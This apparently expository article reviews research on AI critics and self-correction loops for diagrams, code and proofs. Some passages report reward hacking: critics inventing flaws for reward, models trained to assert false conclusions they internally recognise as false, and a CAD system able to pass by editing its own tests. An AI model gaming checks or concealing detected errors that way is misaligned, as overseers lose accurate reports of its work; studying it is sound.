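The last row falls from first place to last when GPT-6 Astra is the judge. Uniformly stricter judging would lower the scores but keep the order. Lange and colleagues attribute the change to small drawing errors, such as disconnected arrows, that GPT-6 Astra penalises and Gemini 3.1 Pro overlooks. In one figure, a line carrying visual features stopped above a label instead of entering its intended network. Gemini found no serious error, while GPT-6 Astra identified the missing connection and failed the figure on faithfulness.

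How useful the critics appear also depends on the judge. AutoIllustrate's critics raised faithfulness by 6.8 points when GPT-6 Astra judged the figures, but by only 0.9 when Gemini did. If the critics mostly repair small structural errors, a judge that misses those errors will score the repaired figures only slightly higher. But the critics used GPT-5.5, from the same developer as GPT-6 Astra, so GPT-6 Astra may also miss errors that the critics miss. Only human ratings of the same figures could show which gain is more accurate.

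### Can the critic see the arrows?

The developers' suspicion is plausible, because even GPT-5.6 reads the connections in clean synthetic diagrams less accurately than the boxes. Some arrows are also much harder to read than others. *Benchmarking and Evaluating VLMs for Software Architecture Diagram Understanding* (2026) tested models on a set of hard cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered 87% of those with long arrows, 53% of those with several arrows, 33% of those with arrows that didn't point to the right, and 7% of those with overlapping arrows. Even the best model got only 33% of the overlapping-arrow cases right. There were probably only about 15 cases of each kind, since the percentages are all multiples of one-fifteenth, but the differences are large. A diagram with 20 arrows is likely to contain several of the harder kinds.

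Bias toward the expected direction can also make a model misread a reversed arrow, as it did in *Prior Bias in Vision Language Models on UML Diagram Interpretation*. PaperBanana's Critic receives the method text and the description, which both specify where each arrow should point. If it reports that direction instead of the one drawn, it will approve a reversed arrow, and a sharper image won't prevent the mistake.

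This bias varies widely between models. Reversing the arrows lowered the scores of the eight open models in the UML test by an average of 33 points, but the published averages imply a drop of only about 5 points for the other two. GPT-6 Astra's verdict on the disconnected line also suggests that a better critic can detect some of these errors. PaperBanana's critic dates from before January 2026, so a current model might catch more of them.

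### Can the image model carry out the correction?

A wrong arrow can survive review even when the critic notices it, because the image model may be unable to draw the right one. When GPT-Image-1.5 replaced Nano-Banana-Pro in *PaperBanana*'s system, faithfulness fell from 45.8 to 16.0, and good planning and criticism could not make up for the weaker model. *PaperBanana* attributes the drop to that model's difficulty with following instructions and rendering text.

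*PaperBanana-Interact* (Wu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, August 2026) measured more directly how well systems carry out correct requests. It listed 3,518 requirements for the 292 test diagrams, based on the human-drawn versions. A simulated user then pointed out one unmet requirement per turn, for up to five turns, so the critic didn't have to find the problems. When Nano Banana Pro edited the picture directly, it met 56% of the requests in the turn they were made. A simple extension of PaperBanana, which revised the description and redrew the figure, met 69%.

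So between 30% and 40% of correct requests failed at the first attempt. These requests covered content, layout and style, so the rate for arrows alone may be different. LEDGE tested image editors with oracle instructions for ordinary pictures and found that most failures remained. A similar test for diagrams, with a person listing the wrong arrows in each draft, would show how much of the problem comes from the critic missing errors and how much from the image model failing to fix them.

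Hakimov, D'Agostini and colleagues (2026), in *The Image Reconstruction Game*, separated the two roles by swapping models. One model, the describer, sees a target image and tells an image generator, which never sees the target, how to reproduce it. After each attempt, the describer compares the two images and either asks for changes or stops, with a limit of ten turns. The 140 targets included geometric figures, function graphs, charts and photographs.

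The describer affected the quality of the final image more than the generator did. Images scored about one point higher out of ten with GPT-5.2 as the describer than with Qwen3-VL-30B. But the generator determined whether further turns helped. With GPT-5.2 as the describer, images by Gemini 3.1's image model generally improved over the turns, while those by GPT-Image-1.5 ended up worse than the first attempt in about a third of cases.

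The first description also affected how much revision helped. When the researchers limited GPT-5.2 to 10 tokens per turn, GPT-Image-1.5's first images were sparse and later turns usually improved them. With 200 tokens, the first images were much better, so later turns had less to improve and could damage more of what was already good. The final images were still better with 200 tokens, so a large improvement during revision can simply result from a poor first image.

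### What redrawing damages

An image model that corrects one arrow may change others. Wu and colleagues measured this as forgetting, the share of requests that a system met at first but undid in a later turn. In one example, a system added the prefix "U-Net:" to two labels at the user's request, then lost it while restyling the same boxes. The forgetting rate was 19% for both Nano Banana Pro and the simple extension of PaperBanana.

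Editing the existing picture did more damage than redrawing the whole figure. The initial figures scored 50.3 for overall quality, using PaperBanana's comparison with human figures. After five turns, the score fell to 19.0 when Nano Banana Pro edited the picture, but only to 47.1 when the system revised the description and redrew the figure each time. Repeated edits can pass distortions from one picture to the next, which redrawing avoids. Both methods lost requests equally often, so redrawing protects the look of a figure better than its details.

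*PaperBanana-Interact* reduces the damage with a critic that checks each new drawing against the current request, all earlier requests, the source text and the general presentation. It can redraw the figure up to ten times per turn. This lowered forgetting from 19% to 13% and raised quality to 61.2. The same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, simulated the user, powered the agents and judged the figures, so the judge may have missed the same errors as the agents. But a human annotator also preferred these figures to the simple extension's in 77% of comparisons.

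AutoIllustrate avoids much of this risk by correcting the editable file, where a change to one arrow needn't affect the rest. But an image model then restyles the finished diagram, and Lange and colleagues report that this step tends to turn one-way arrows into two-way ones. In one published example, an arrow labelled "No weight transport" gained a second head that the editable version didn't have. The system compares the restyled figure with the editable one to catch such changes, and it returns the plain version if no restyled one passes. The check therefore apparently missed the added arrowhead.

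### Accepting too easily

*Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (Reux, Acher and colleagues, June 2026) studied a loop in which a verifier's verdict decides when to stop. In each of 100 tasks, a model received a drawing made in TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams with code, and an instruction to change it, such as removing a shark's teeth. The verifier scored the result and gave feedback, and the loop stopped at a perfect score or after five rounds. Eight people rated the drawings from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a perfect edit.

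The table shows how the verifiers performed at their best thresholds, which were at or close to a perfect score. Recall here is the share of perfect edits that the verifier accepted, and precision is the share of accepted edits that were perfect. (In the earlier table of flow diagrams, the two terms described rejections.)

| Editor | Verifier | What the verifier saw | Recall (%) | Precision (%) |
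|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | Code | 96.7 | 68.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | Images | 82.2 | 76.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | Both | 95.2 | 71.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | Gemini 3 Flash | Both | 85.7 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | Qwen3-VL-30B | Both | 89.7 | 27.7 |

The verifiers rarely rejected a perfect edit, but they accepted many faulty ones. Gemini's best F1 on its own edits was 81.5%. Another verifier reached 75.1% on Gemini's edits at its best threshold, which was zero and so accepted every edit. About 60% of the edits in that verifier's loop were perfect. If the share was similar in the loop where Gemini scored 81.5%, Gemini accepted more than half of the faulty edits there.

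Showing Gemini the code as well as the images made it accept more of its own edits, including faulty ones. It may have treated the code as evidence that the drawing had changed as requested, or it may have been too lenient in uncertain cases. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

More elaborate verifiers didn't solve the problem. One wrote programs to measure and analyse the image, and scored an F1 of 81.4% on Gemini's edits, almost the same as the best simple verifier. Another split the instruction into separate properties, checked each one, and scored lower, at 77.5%. A third, the one that did best by accepting everything, combined image segmentation with ready-made tests for colour, position, size and other features.

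Feedback from Gemini helped Qwen more than it helped Gemini itself. Qwen made 20 to 24 perfect edits out of 100 before feedback and 33 to 36 after it, while Gemini started with about 75 and gained only 2 to 5. A fixed message saying that the edit had not been applied also helped Qwen a little, but it made Gemini worse because more of Gemini's edits were already good and could be spoiled by another attempt.

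Accurate stopping helped Gemini most. Reux and colleagues built a verifier that scored how closely a drawing resembled versions people had rated perfect, but gave no advice. Gemini reached 85 perfect edits with it, while Qwen gained only about 2. A real system couldn't use this verifier because, like the answer key in the early studies of self-correction, it relies on having approved answers in advance. Still, the extra edits show how much Gemini had lost by accepting flawed drawings.

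In a sample of 138 revisions, the researchers also found feedback that was correct but too vague, incomplete or unrelated to the original instruction. Sometimes the editor ignored good feedback or made invisible changes, such as reformatting the code. Most revisions left the quality unchanged, mainly because Qwen couldn't apply the feedback. Every drawing that became perfect had received precise, complete feedback that said what to change.

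Early acceptance also appeared in the Image Reconstruction Game. When Qwen was the describer, most games ended after the first image, although its final scores were lower than GPT-5.2's. Automated judges were also more lenient than people. Hakimov and colleagues report that, for hard geometric figures by GPT-5.2 and GPT-Image-1.5, people gave an average rating of 4.4 out of 10, while three models gave averages of 5.7 to 6.6. The human raters agreed only moderately with each other, so their scores are a rough standard.

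PaperBanana always runs three rounds, so a hasty verdict from the critic can't end the loop early. But if the critic approves a wrong arrow, its feedback won't include a correction, and the next drawing can only fix the arrow by chance.

### How unseen errors cap the loop

The 20-arrow diagram shows how these causes combine. Suppose the image model draws each arrow wrongly with probability 5%, independently of the others. The first draft is fully correct with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%. In the first round, the critic detects 30% of the wrong arrows on average, and the editor fixes half of those. For now, assume that revision never makes a correct arrow wrong.

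The result after several rounds depends on which errors the critic misses. If every wrong arrow has a 30% chance of being seen in each round, then each round fixes 15% of those that remain. The chance of a fully correct figure after t rounds is

(1 − 0.05 × 0.85^t)²⁰

which is 54% after three rounds. Now suppose instead that 70% of the wrong arrows fall in a blind spot and the critic always sees the other 30%. The editor halves the visible errors in each round but never touches the rest, so the chance is

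(1 − 0.05 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5^t))²⁰

This gives 47% after three rounds. As t grows, 0.5^t shrinks to zero and the chance approaches (1 − 0.05 × 0.7)²⁰, or 49%. For n arrows, an error rate e and a share s of errors that the critic never sees, the limit is

Ceiling = (1 − e × s)ⁿ

Like the ceiling on repeated accept-or-reject checks, it depends on the errors that no check catches. The table shows the percentage chance that a figure is fully correct. In the last column, all errors are again equally visible, but each revision also spoils 1% of the correct arrows.

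| Rounds | All errors equally visible | 70% of errors never seen | Equally visible, but 1% of correct arrows spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| 1 | 42 | 42 | 34 |
| 2 | 48 | 45 | 33 |
| 3 | 54 | 47 | 32 |
| 5 | 64 | 49 | 31 |
| 10 | 82 | 49 | 29 |
| No limit | 100 | 49 | 28 |

The first two cases are identical after one round, so a developer who measures only one round can't tell whether more rounds will help. A perfect editor would reach the 49% ceiling in the first round but wouldn't raise it. Halving either the share of unseen errors or the image model's error rate would raise the ceiling to 70%, because the ceiling depends only on the product of the two.

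Real loops do level off. *PaperBanana-Interact* scored 43.5 for overall quality with a limit of one redraw per turn, 53.3 with three, 60.6 with five and 61.2 with ten. This levelling off resembles the column with unseen errors, but the score covers much more than arrows, and a judge's blind spots could also flatten it.

The last column shows that spoiling even a small share of correct arrows can cancel the benefit of criticism. An average first draft has 19 correct arrows and one wrong one. Each round fixes 15% of the wrong arrows, or 0.15 per figure, but spoils 1% of the correct ones, or 0.19 per figure. This loop would reduce errors only if it spoiled less than about 0.8% of the correct arrows per round.

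PaperBanana may differ from all three columns because its Visualizer never sees the previous drawing. If the description is already correct and every drawing is an independent attempt, each drawing has a 36% chance of being fully correct, and the third is no more likely to be right than the first. The chance that at least one of three is fully correct is 74%, but someone has to recognise which one it is. The figures in the *PaperBanana* paper were chosen this way, by generating several candidates and picking the best by hand.

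## Can critics be trained to catch small errors?

Training can help a critic catch errors it used to miss, which allows a self-correction loop to fix more of them. It can also teach the critic to report errors that don't exist, and an editor that acts on those reports damages correct work. The outcome depends on which errors the critic trains on and what the training rewards.

### Where the training errors come from

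Training a critic requires examples of work with known flaws. People can insert an error into sound work and record what they changed. This gives an exact description of the error, but people may not make the same errors as models. A program can also find errors, as the object detector did for LEDGE's image critic, but only those it can check. Finally, a model can attempt many problems and have its results marked by experts, by another model or against an answer key. These errors are realistic, but the mark may show only that an answer is wrong, not where the error is.

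A critic can learn by imitating good critiques. In reinforcement learning, it instead writes several critiques, each receives a score, and training makes critiques like the higher-scoring ones more likely.

### Why critics invent flaws

Suppose the critic of the 20-arrow diagram earns one point for each wrong arrow it reports and loses nothing for a false report. Its best strategy is to report all 20 arrows. Now suppose each false report costs c points. If an arrow has probability p of being wrong, reporting it earns p − (1 − p) × c on average, which is positive only if

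p > c / (1 + c)

With a penalty of a quarter of a point, the critic should report any arrow that is more than 20% likely to be wrong, and with a penalty of four points, that threshold rises to 80%. The penalty changes how much suspicion justifies a report but doesn't make the critic any better at reading arrows. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) demonstrates this with a 7-billion-parameter critic of mathematics solutions. One change to the reward raised precision and lowered recall, and another did the reverse.

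Critics can invent flaws even when false reports earn nothing. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained two small models to judge short Python programs, half of which contained a bug. A model could call a program buggy and supply an input to make it fail, which earned r points if the input worked and nothing otherwise. It could also call the program correct, which earned b points even if the program had a bug, just as a buggy program can pass a test suite that misses the bug. If the model finds a working input with probability p, reporting a bug in a buggy program earns more points on average than calling it correct when p × r is greater than b.

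When p × r was 95% of b, both models almost stopped reporting bugs. When it was three times b, they flagged 93% and 87% of the buggy programs, but they also rejected 55% and 48% of the correct ones, up from 20% and 26% before training. Bottman and Oblomkov attribute this to spillover, in which an update that makes the verdict "buggy" more likely for one program also makes it more likely for others. At twice b, the models accepted about as many correct programs as before training. Each result comes from a single run per model, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

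### Flaws that a model recognises but doesn't state

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained OpenAI models to imitate critiques that people had written of summaries. Human evaluators then saw eight model critiques of each summary, which they could use, edit or ignore. With this help, they found about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. When a summary's writer had deliberately made a flaw hard to spot, evaluators found it 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers judged 71% of the evaluators' criticisms valid with help and 73% without, so the rate of false criticisms hardly changed.

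The researchers also compared two ways of using a model to choose the better of two answers. One used the model's yes-or-no judgement of whether each answer had a flaw. The other used its written critiques, with people or a program deciding whether the flaws it named were real. On summaries and logic puzzles, the yes-or-no judgement chose better answers, so the models had information they left out of their critiques. On addition and reading comprehension, the critiques did better. On summaries, the gap was no smaller for larger models. Some of that gap may never close, because a yes-or-no judgement can rely on clues such as a careless author's writing style, which aren't flaws a critique could name.

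Rewards can also cause a model not to report errors it can detect. In a logic task, Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded models for claiming, without proof, that a conclusion followed from a set of rules. In ten runs, the models learned to make this claim in most cases where it was false. A simple classifier fitted to the original model's internal activations could still tell the true cases from the false ones in all ten runs, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99.

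### CriticGPT

OpenAI's next critic, CriticGPT, learned from human ratings instead of by imitation. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. They also asked the contractors to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code. A second model learned to predict these ratings, and CriticGPT was trained to write critiques with high predicted ratings.

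Knowing the bug in advance helped the contractors agree on which critiques were good. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse, probably because the ratings were less consistent.

CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors who typically spent 50 minutes on each review. On code with naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred model critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The researchers estimated that a larger model without CriticGPT's training would have needed about 30 times as much pre-training computation to catch as many inserted bugs.

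Critiques that made more claims caught more bugs, but they also contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints. McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade-off by generating 28 critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

predicted rating + λ × number of passages criticised

A larger λ favours longer critiques, so a user can change the balance between catching bugs and making false claims without retraining the critic. The researchers did not know which balance was best for training other models. Without this search, CriticGPT made fewer false claims than ChatGPT but could also miss more of the natural bugs. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer invented ones. In an automatic loop, nobody removes the invented bugs before the editor acts on the critique.

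CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a human rater had called flawless, most of which were not about code. When it reported a problem, people who read the critique substantially lowered the answer's rating in 24% of cases, compared with 6% for a second rater working without critiques. The comparison favours CriticGPT because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged. Even among those answers, about three-quarters of its reports didn't reveal a serious problem.

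### Code reviewers in daily use

OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) announced GPT-5-Codex, a model with specific training in code review. CriticGPT had worked on short pieces of code, but the new reviewer can search a whole project and run its tests. In OpenAI's evaluation, experienced engineers rated its comments as incorrect or unimportant less often than GPT-5's.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they accepted a somewhat lower catch rate in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy reviewer. By their rule, a comment is worth making if the following is positive:

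P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

For example, if a correct comment saves 60 minutes, checking any comment takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 15, a comment is worth making when it is more than 27% likely to be correct.

A critic that trains another model needs a different balance between catching errors and avoiding false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues prefer such a critic to catch as many errors as possible, even if it is oversensitive. *OS-Themis* (2026) similarly concludes that, for agents that operate graphical interfaces, rejecting a few more successful attempts is worthwhile if it means accepting fewer failed ones, as long as enough successes still earn a reward.

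At OpenAI, developers revised their code after 53% of the reviewer's comments on human-written changes and 46% of those on changes written entirely by Codex. These percentages don't measure the false-alarm rate, because a developer may ignore a valid comment or follow a mistaken one.

In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) from Carnegie Mellon and Microsoft asked models to review 1,000 past code changes from public projects. Each change had a bug that people had later confirmed, but the models weren't told that a bug existed. Claude Opus 4.6 named the bug in its top five comments in 47.7% of cases, and Claude Opus 5, released about five months later, did so in 71.9%. These are general models, so the improvement isn't necessarily due to training in criticism.

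Claude Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had found before a code change was accepted, but 64.2% of the bugs that people found only after it was accepted. Models also did worse on bugs that required understanding distant parts of the code. On changes from private company projects, catch rates fell by up to 25.5%. Catching those bugs more often required knowledge of the wider project, and the models could not have seen the code in training.

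The score doesn't penalise false alarms. Every change contains a known bug, so a reviewer that names it gets full credit even if its other four comments are wrong. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) avoids this problem by reporting a false-positive rate beside every catch rate.

### Training a model to correct its own answers

The critics above review finished work, often another model's. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained a single Gemini model to answer, recheck and revise without outside help. Their method, SCoRe, was designed to avoid two failures.

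In the first failed attempt, the researchers trained a model to imitate corrections, using pairs of wrong and right answers collected before training began. The model got better at correcting those wrong answers but worse at correcting the ones it produced itself, because training had changed the mistakes it made.

Reinforcement learning solves this by training on the model's current answers, but it led to the second failure, which the researchers call collapse. When they rewarded the model for a correct second answer, both answers improved together, and the model learned to repeat the first one. On the training data, repeating a good first answer earns as much as successfully correcting a poor one, so the reward doesn't favor learning to correct.

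SCoRe therefore has two stages. In the first, only the second answer earns a reward, and a penalty keeps the first answers close to those of the original model. The model can then gain only by improving on its first answer. In the second stage, both answers earn a reward, with a bonus for progress:

Bonus = α × (score of second answer − score of first answer)

If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0 and α is 2, the model's total reward is 3 for correcting an error, 2 for keeping a right answer, 0 for staying wrong and −1 for spoiling a right answer. In principle, the model could increase its reward by getting the first answer wrong on purpose, but this evidently didn't happen, because its first answers became more accurate. The table gives results on 500 competition mathematics problems, as percentages of all problems.

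| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Imitating wrong–right pairs | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Kumar and colleagues report that their training method, SCoRe, improved self-correction by 15.6 points. Revision lowered the model's accuracy by 11.2 points before training and raised it by 4.4 points afterward. SCoRe mainly taught the model to leave right answers alone, since 14.4 points of the improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong ones. After revision, the SCoRe model scored 2.6 points higher than the first attempts of a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning to answer only once, which scored 61.8%.

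Both stages mattered, since revision gained only 2.2 points without the first and 2.6 without the bonus. Revision also beat voting alone on the same budget of 32 responses per problem, which many earlier methods had failed to do. Voting alone raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while revising 16 answers once each and then voting raised it by 10.5. The researchers trained only one round of revision, so later rounds may work less well.

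Later work has refined the reward. *ReCrit* (2026) assigns a separate value to each of the four outcomes, with the strongest reward for correcting an error and the strongest penalty for changing a right answer to a wrong one. *ProCrit* (2026), which trains a separate critic to help detect sarcasm, gives part of the reward only when the critic's feedback improves another model's revision.

### Does learning to verify also help a model solve problems?

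Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, rewarded models only for judging their own solutions correctly. At each training step, the model solved a batch of mathematics problems, and a program checked its final answers against the answer key. The researchers then had the model judge equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so it couldn't do well by always giving the same verdict. They compared this method with ordinary training, which rewards right solutions.

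The table shows how accurately three Qwen2.5 models judged solutions written by another model, and how many problems they solved themselves, averaged over six tests. All figures are percentages.

| Model size | Judging, before training | Judging, trained to solve | Judging, trained to verify | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 | 20.2 | 21.7 |
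| 3 billion | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 | 28.5 | 29.5 |
| 7 billion | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 | 38.9 | 38.4 |

Models trained only to verify solutions solved about as many problems as models trained to solve them, and the largest verification-trained model wrote solutions about a quarter as long. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave the smallest and largest models their best average scores, 22.7% and 40.3%.

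The benefit for judging is less clear. Verification training beat ordinary training by 16 points for the smallest model but by less than one point for the largest. Chen and colleagues did not test any model above 7 billion parameters. Their single accuracy figure also doesn't show whether the trained models caught more wrong solutions or rejected fewer right ones.

### Checking the critic's criticisms

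Proofs are a harder test, because one invalid step can ruin an argument that reaches a true conclusion. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had experts score model-written proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). They then trained a verifier to list a proof's problems and predict its score, with a reward that depended on how close the prediction was to the expert's score.

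This left a loophole. If a proof deserved 0, the verifier could predict 0, justify it with an invented flaw and still earn the full reward. The researchers therefore asked experts to rate the verifier's analyses and trained a second verifier to predict those ratings. It checks whether the reported problems exist and whether they justify the score. The first verifier's reward, for a response in the required format, became

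closeness of score × quality of analysis

A correct score with a worthless explanation now receives no reward. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the true improvement may be smaller because the second verifier supplied both these ratings and the reward. The first verifier predicted scores as accurately as before, so the change made its criticisms more truthful but apparently didn't help it recognise more of the flawed proofs. The reward also doesn't require the verifier to list every error, since naming one fatal gap can justify a score of 0 even if the proof has two.

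Shao and colleagues next trained a model to write proofs and assess them in the same response. The proof determined 76% of the reward and the assessment 24%. If a proof was fatally flawed, the model received 0.24 for describing the flaw accurately and nothing for claiming the proof was perfect. Before this training, the model had tended to approve its own proofs even when the verifier easily found flaws in them.

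The finished system could keep 64 candidate proofs, check each 64 times and revise the best for up to 16 rounds. Experts judged that it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. The proofs that the experts accepted as complete had passed all 64 checks, and on the other problems the model usually identified the real flaws in its work. This is strong evidence that training can produce a useful critic of fine-grained errors, though the tests covered few problems and each took a lot of computation.

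### New kinds of error and stronger generators

A critic may learn to recognise the errors it was trained on without learning to find others. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tested this with three small models on four-digit multiplication and small sudokus. They inserted errors into a fifth of the training solutions and followed each error with an admission of the mistake and the correct step. They then had the models continue from solutions that ended in an error.

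The models recognised inserted errors far more often than natural ones. Qwen2.5's recognition rate on sudoku fell from 94% for inserted errors to 8% for natural ones, and Gemma 3's on multiplication fell from 83% to 20%. In the best case, Qwen2.5 on multiplication, recognition fell only from 100% to 78%, but successful correction fell from 99% to 40%.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the context of an error matters. A model tends to make a particular slip in particular situations, and random insertion puts the same slip elsewhere. Unfamiliar mistakes don't explain the result, because for multiplication, the program that inserted errors could exactly reproduce at least 95% of a sample of natural errors.

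Inserted errors can still be useful. CriticGPT trained mostly on them, and it caught more natural bugs and made fewer false claims than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training. But CriticGPT was much larger, reviewed finished code and learned from bugs that people had deliberately made subtle. *ProofVerifier* (2026) reports 82.4% accuracy for its 32-billion-parameter proof verifier, and its 8-billion-parameter verifier improved on all three types of error in a set of 97 flawed proofs.

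Stronger generators are a harder test for trained critics. LEDGE's trained critic closed much less of the gap to the oracle on pictures from a stronger image generator. OpenAI's reviewer caught a smaller share of the known bugs in code written by Codex than in code written by people, and the share fell faster when the reviewer had less computation. That test used only bugs that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, so it can't measure how many bugs both had missed.

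Improving the generator doesn't automatically improve the critic, even when they are the same model. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) found that a model that avoids an error in its own proofs may still miss that error in someone else's. DeepSeekMath-V2 deals with this by retraining the verifier on the newest generator's proofs, which requires new labels each time.

### When the training labels miss small errors

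A critic trained on incorrect labels can learn to approve the errors it should catch. Chen and colleagues labelled a solution correct if its final answer matched the key, even if a step was wrong. In VISCO, the test of critics on questions about pictures, 16% of the answers with a correct result contained a faulty step. Training on final-answer labels would reward a critic for approving all of those answers.

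Software tests have the same weakness when they miss a bug. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* describes a related problem in measuring critics. If a program's written specification doesn't determine the right value, a catch rate based on the test suite depends as much on the benchmark as on the critic.

Shao and colleagues eventually replaced human labels with automatic ones. The verifier analysed each new proof several times, and the second verifier checked any problems the first one reported. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score were confirmed, the proof received that score. If no analysis found a genuine problem, the proof counted as complete. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts, and report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement.

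Running more analyses, like repeating other checks, doesn't catch an error that the verifier consistently misses. The flawed proof then enters the next round of training labeled as complete. Correcting that label takes a check that doesn't miss the same errors, such as review by a human expert or a formal proof checker.

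## Which outside checks catch errors that a critic misses?

A program that computes the property being checked, instead of judging how the output reads, can catch errors that a model overlooks. It can run code on an input whose correct output is known, check each step of a proof against the rules of logic, or compare the links in a diagram with a list of required ones.

### Why a computed check has different blind spots

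Suppose a loop should add the numbers from 1 to n but stops at n − 1. A critic that reads the code may miss the error, as the generator did, because the code closely resembles thousands of correct loops. Running the code with n = 5 reveals the error no matter how natural the code looks, because the result is 10 instead of 15.

In Han's theory of repeated checks, a is the chance that a check accepts a given wrong answer. If the check is a program that always gives the same result for the same output, a is 0 when the error breaks the rule it tests and 1 when it doesn't, so running it again adds nothing. Such a check can miss many errors. For example, one that only confirms that code runs without crashing will accept code that returns a wrong number. But the check's developer can state in advance which errors it will miss and choose another check to cover them.

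### Running code against tests

A software test pairs an input with an expected result. Here are three tests of the faulty loop:

| n | Expected sum | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Pass |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Fail |
| 5 | 15 | 10 | Fail |

The first test passes because the sum is 0 either way, so a test suite with only that test would accept the faulty code. Tests check only some inputs, so a program that passes them may still fail on others.

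Tests can miss an error when the same model writes both the code and the expected results. If it misreads "from 1 to n" as "below n", it will expect a sum of 10 for n = 5, and the faulty code will pass. *Text-to-CAD Evaluation with CADTests* (2026) includes a system with this weakness. One model writes three-dimensional computer-aided designs (CAD) from text descriptions and also writes the tests for them. The tests still improved the designs, but the model can revise the design or the tests after each run, so it can also remove a failure by changing the test.

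### Checking proofs in Lean

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small program at its core, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. If a step doesn't follow, Lean reports the line and what remains to be proved, but the author has to repair the gap.

A well-known false proof that 2 = 1 shows what this involves. Suppose that a = b and that neither is zero.

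1. Multiply both sides by a: a² = ab.
2. Subtract b² from both sides: a² − b² = ab − b².
3. Factorise: (a − b)(a + b) = b(a − b).
4. Cancel a − b: a + b = b.
5. Since a = b, this means 2b = b, so 2 = 1.

Step 4 divides by zero, because a − b = 0. A reader can miss this because cancelling a common factor is routine. Lean's cancellation rule requires a proof that the factor isn't zero, which this argument can't supply, so Lean rejects the step. It would also reject the same step at line 10,000 of a longer proof.

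In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on a standard approximation is extremely hard. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that this proof had a Lean certificate, although almost no human had yet understood any of the proofs. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the conjecture for years, compared the written proof to something by a person on psychedelics. Lean could check the formal version before a reviewer could do much with the written one. Many of the other results had no formal version, and *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, repeats OpenAI's warning that some of these "could have issues".

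Lean can also check proofs that are too long for anyone to read. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). Reading it at one line per second would take about 200 days without a break.

Lean can reject a sound idea, because the formal version may leave out a step that a mathematician would fill in. A rejection shows only that the formal version isn't a complete proof.

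### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Lean checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may differ from what its author meant. For example, subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) stops at zero in Lean, so 2 − 3 = 0, and Lean will accept a proof that n − (n + 1) = 0 for every natural number n. The proof is valid, but someone who reads the minus sign in the usual way will draw a false conclusion from it.

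OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, announced on 26 October 2026, has a milder mismatch between its Lean statement and its paper. The hypothesis held that solving SAT problems takes exponential time in the worst case, even when every clause is short. OpenAI's model found an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than that. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, checked the Lean statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, but with a weaker bound on the running time than the one in OpenAI's paper. The weaker bound still refutes the hypothesis, but the stronger one depends on the written proof.

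Szeider also calculated, though the paper doesn't mention it, that the version of the algorithm with the strongest bound tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is far more than any computer could store. This doesn't invalidate the proof, because the theorem concerns how the running time grows on ever larger inputs, but it means the result doesn't help someone who needs a faster SAT solver.

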